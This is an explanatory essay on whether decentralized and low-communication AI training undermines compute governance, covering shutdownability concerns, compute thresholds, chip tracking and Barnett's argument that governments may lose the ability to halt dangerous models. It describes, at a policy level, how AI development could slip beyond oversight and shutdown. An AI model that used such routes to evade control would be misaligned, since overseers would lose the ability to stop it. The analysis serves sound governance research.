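Researchers disagree about how much these training methods weaken compute governance, the regulation of AI through the chips it needs. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralized training could erode "shutdownability", the ability to stop powerful models. They compare it with publishing a model's weights, which anyone can then copy. Serving a published model to many users still takes specialized chips, usually in large data centers where authorities can intervene. A peer-to-peer network that could both train and run models would have no such obvious place for authorities to intervene.

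Their concern applies mainly to the open network, where progress has been slower than supporters hoped. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in the field had raised about $145 million, and reported a goal of training models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. The largest internet run has only roughly matched a model from 2023. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that works.

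In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball objected to rules based on compute. He argued that a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, while raising it exempts small models that have become as capable as earlier large ones. His example was 8-billion-parameter models that matched the original GPT-4 on key tests within 18 months. He added that decentralized training could make a large run harder for a government to recognize, especially where rules apply to each facility or customer separately.

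*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also warns that distributed training can weaken rules that assume frontier training needs large, detectable clusters.

The objection is much weaker against a threshold that counts all the computation used for a model, as the main thresholds in SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act do, though regulators still have to learn the total. If the government already knows about a run, a threshold only determines whether the rules apply. It gives the government no power over sites abroad.

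Ball was unsure whether the methods would work across different owners, long distances or different chips. Later runs have shown that they can, but none was close to frontier scale, so his doubt about the largest models remains.

Transformer gives reasons to expect governments to keep track of frontier training. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data center computing power to train frontier models, even across several locations. Governments can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud operators already record how much computing and network traffic each customer uses. Large sites and the construction of new fiber routes between them are difficult to hide.

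The argument about chips is stronger than the one about fiber, because low-communication training may need no new cables but still needs at least as many chips. Transformer also cautions that reinforcement learning may reduce the need for large facilities. Even then, visibility solves only part of the problem, because a government may know the address of every site but have authority over just one.

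*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes a more radical objection from the scholar Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks that controlling it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. This argument would be strong if regulators had to control every computer, but a halt order aimed at a frontier run only has to reach enough of the relevant chips, and today those belong to few owners. The paper warns that this could change within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

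Epoch AI expects volunteers and small companies to remain behind the frontier for the rest of this decade because they won't be able to get enough chips. Long is more optimistic and points to Bitcoin as an example of how much equipment a network can attract by paying for it. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. But Bitcoin's specialized machines can't train AI models, so a training network would have to raise new money and compete with the largest companies for AI chips.

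Even a network that stays far behind the frontier could eventually train a model that is dangerous by today's standards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a thousandfold compute gap with today's frontier models would close in 1.7 to 6.3 years, even if the network added no chips. This assumes that the improvements work equally well in low-communication training. Epoch AI similarly concludes, in general terms, that such projects limit which model sizes regulation can affect when enforcement relies on large data centers.

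Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates it as difficult to reverse. He says a halt has to come early because once a dangerous model exists, governments can't easily verify that every copy is gone, and they would have to monitor far smaller clusters. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. He urges governments to prepare controls while most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers.
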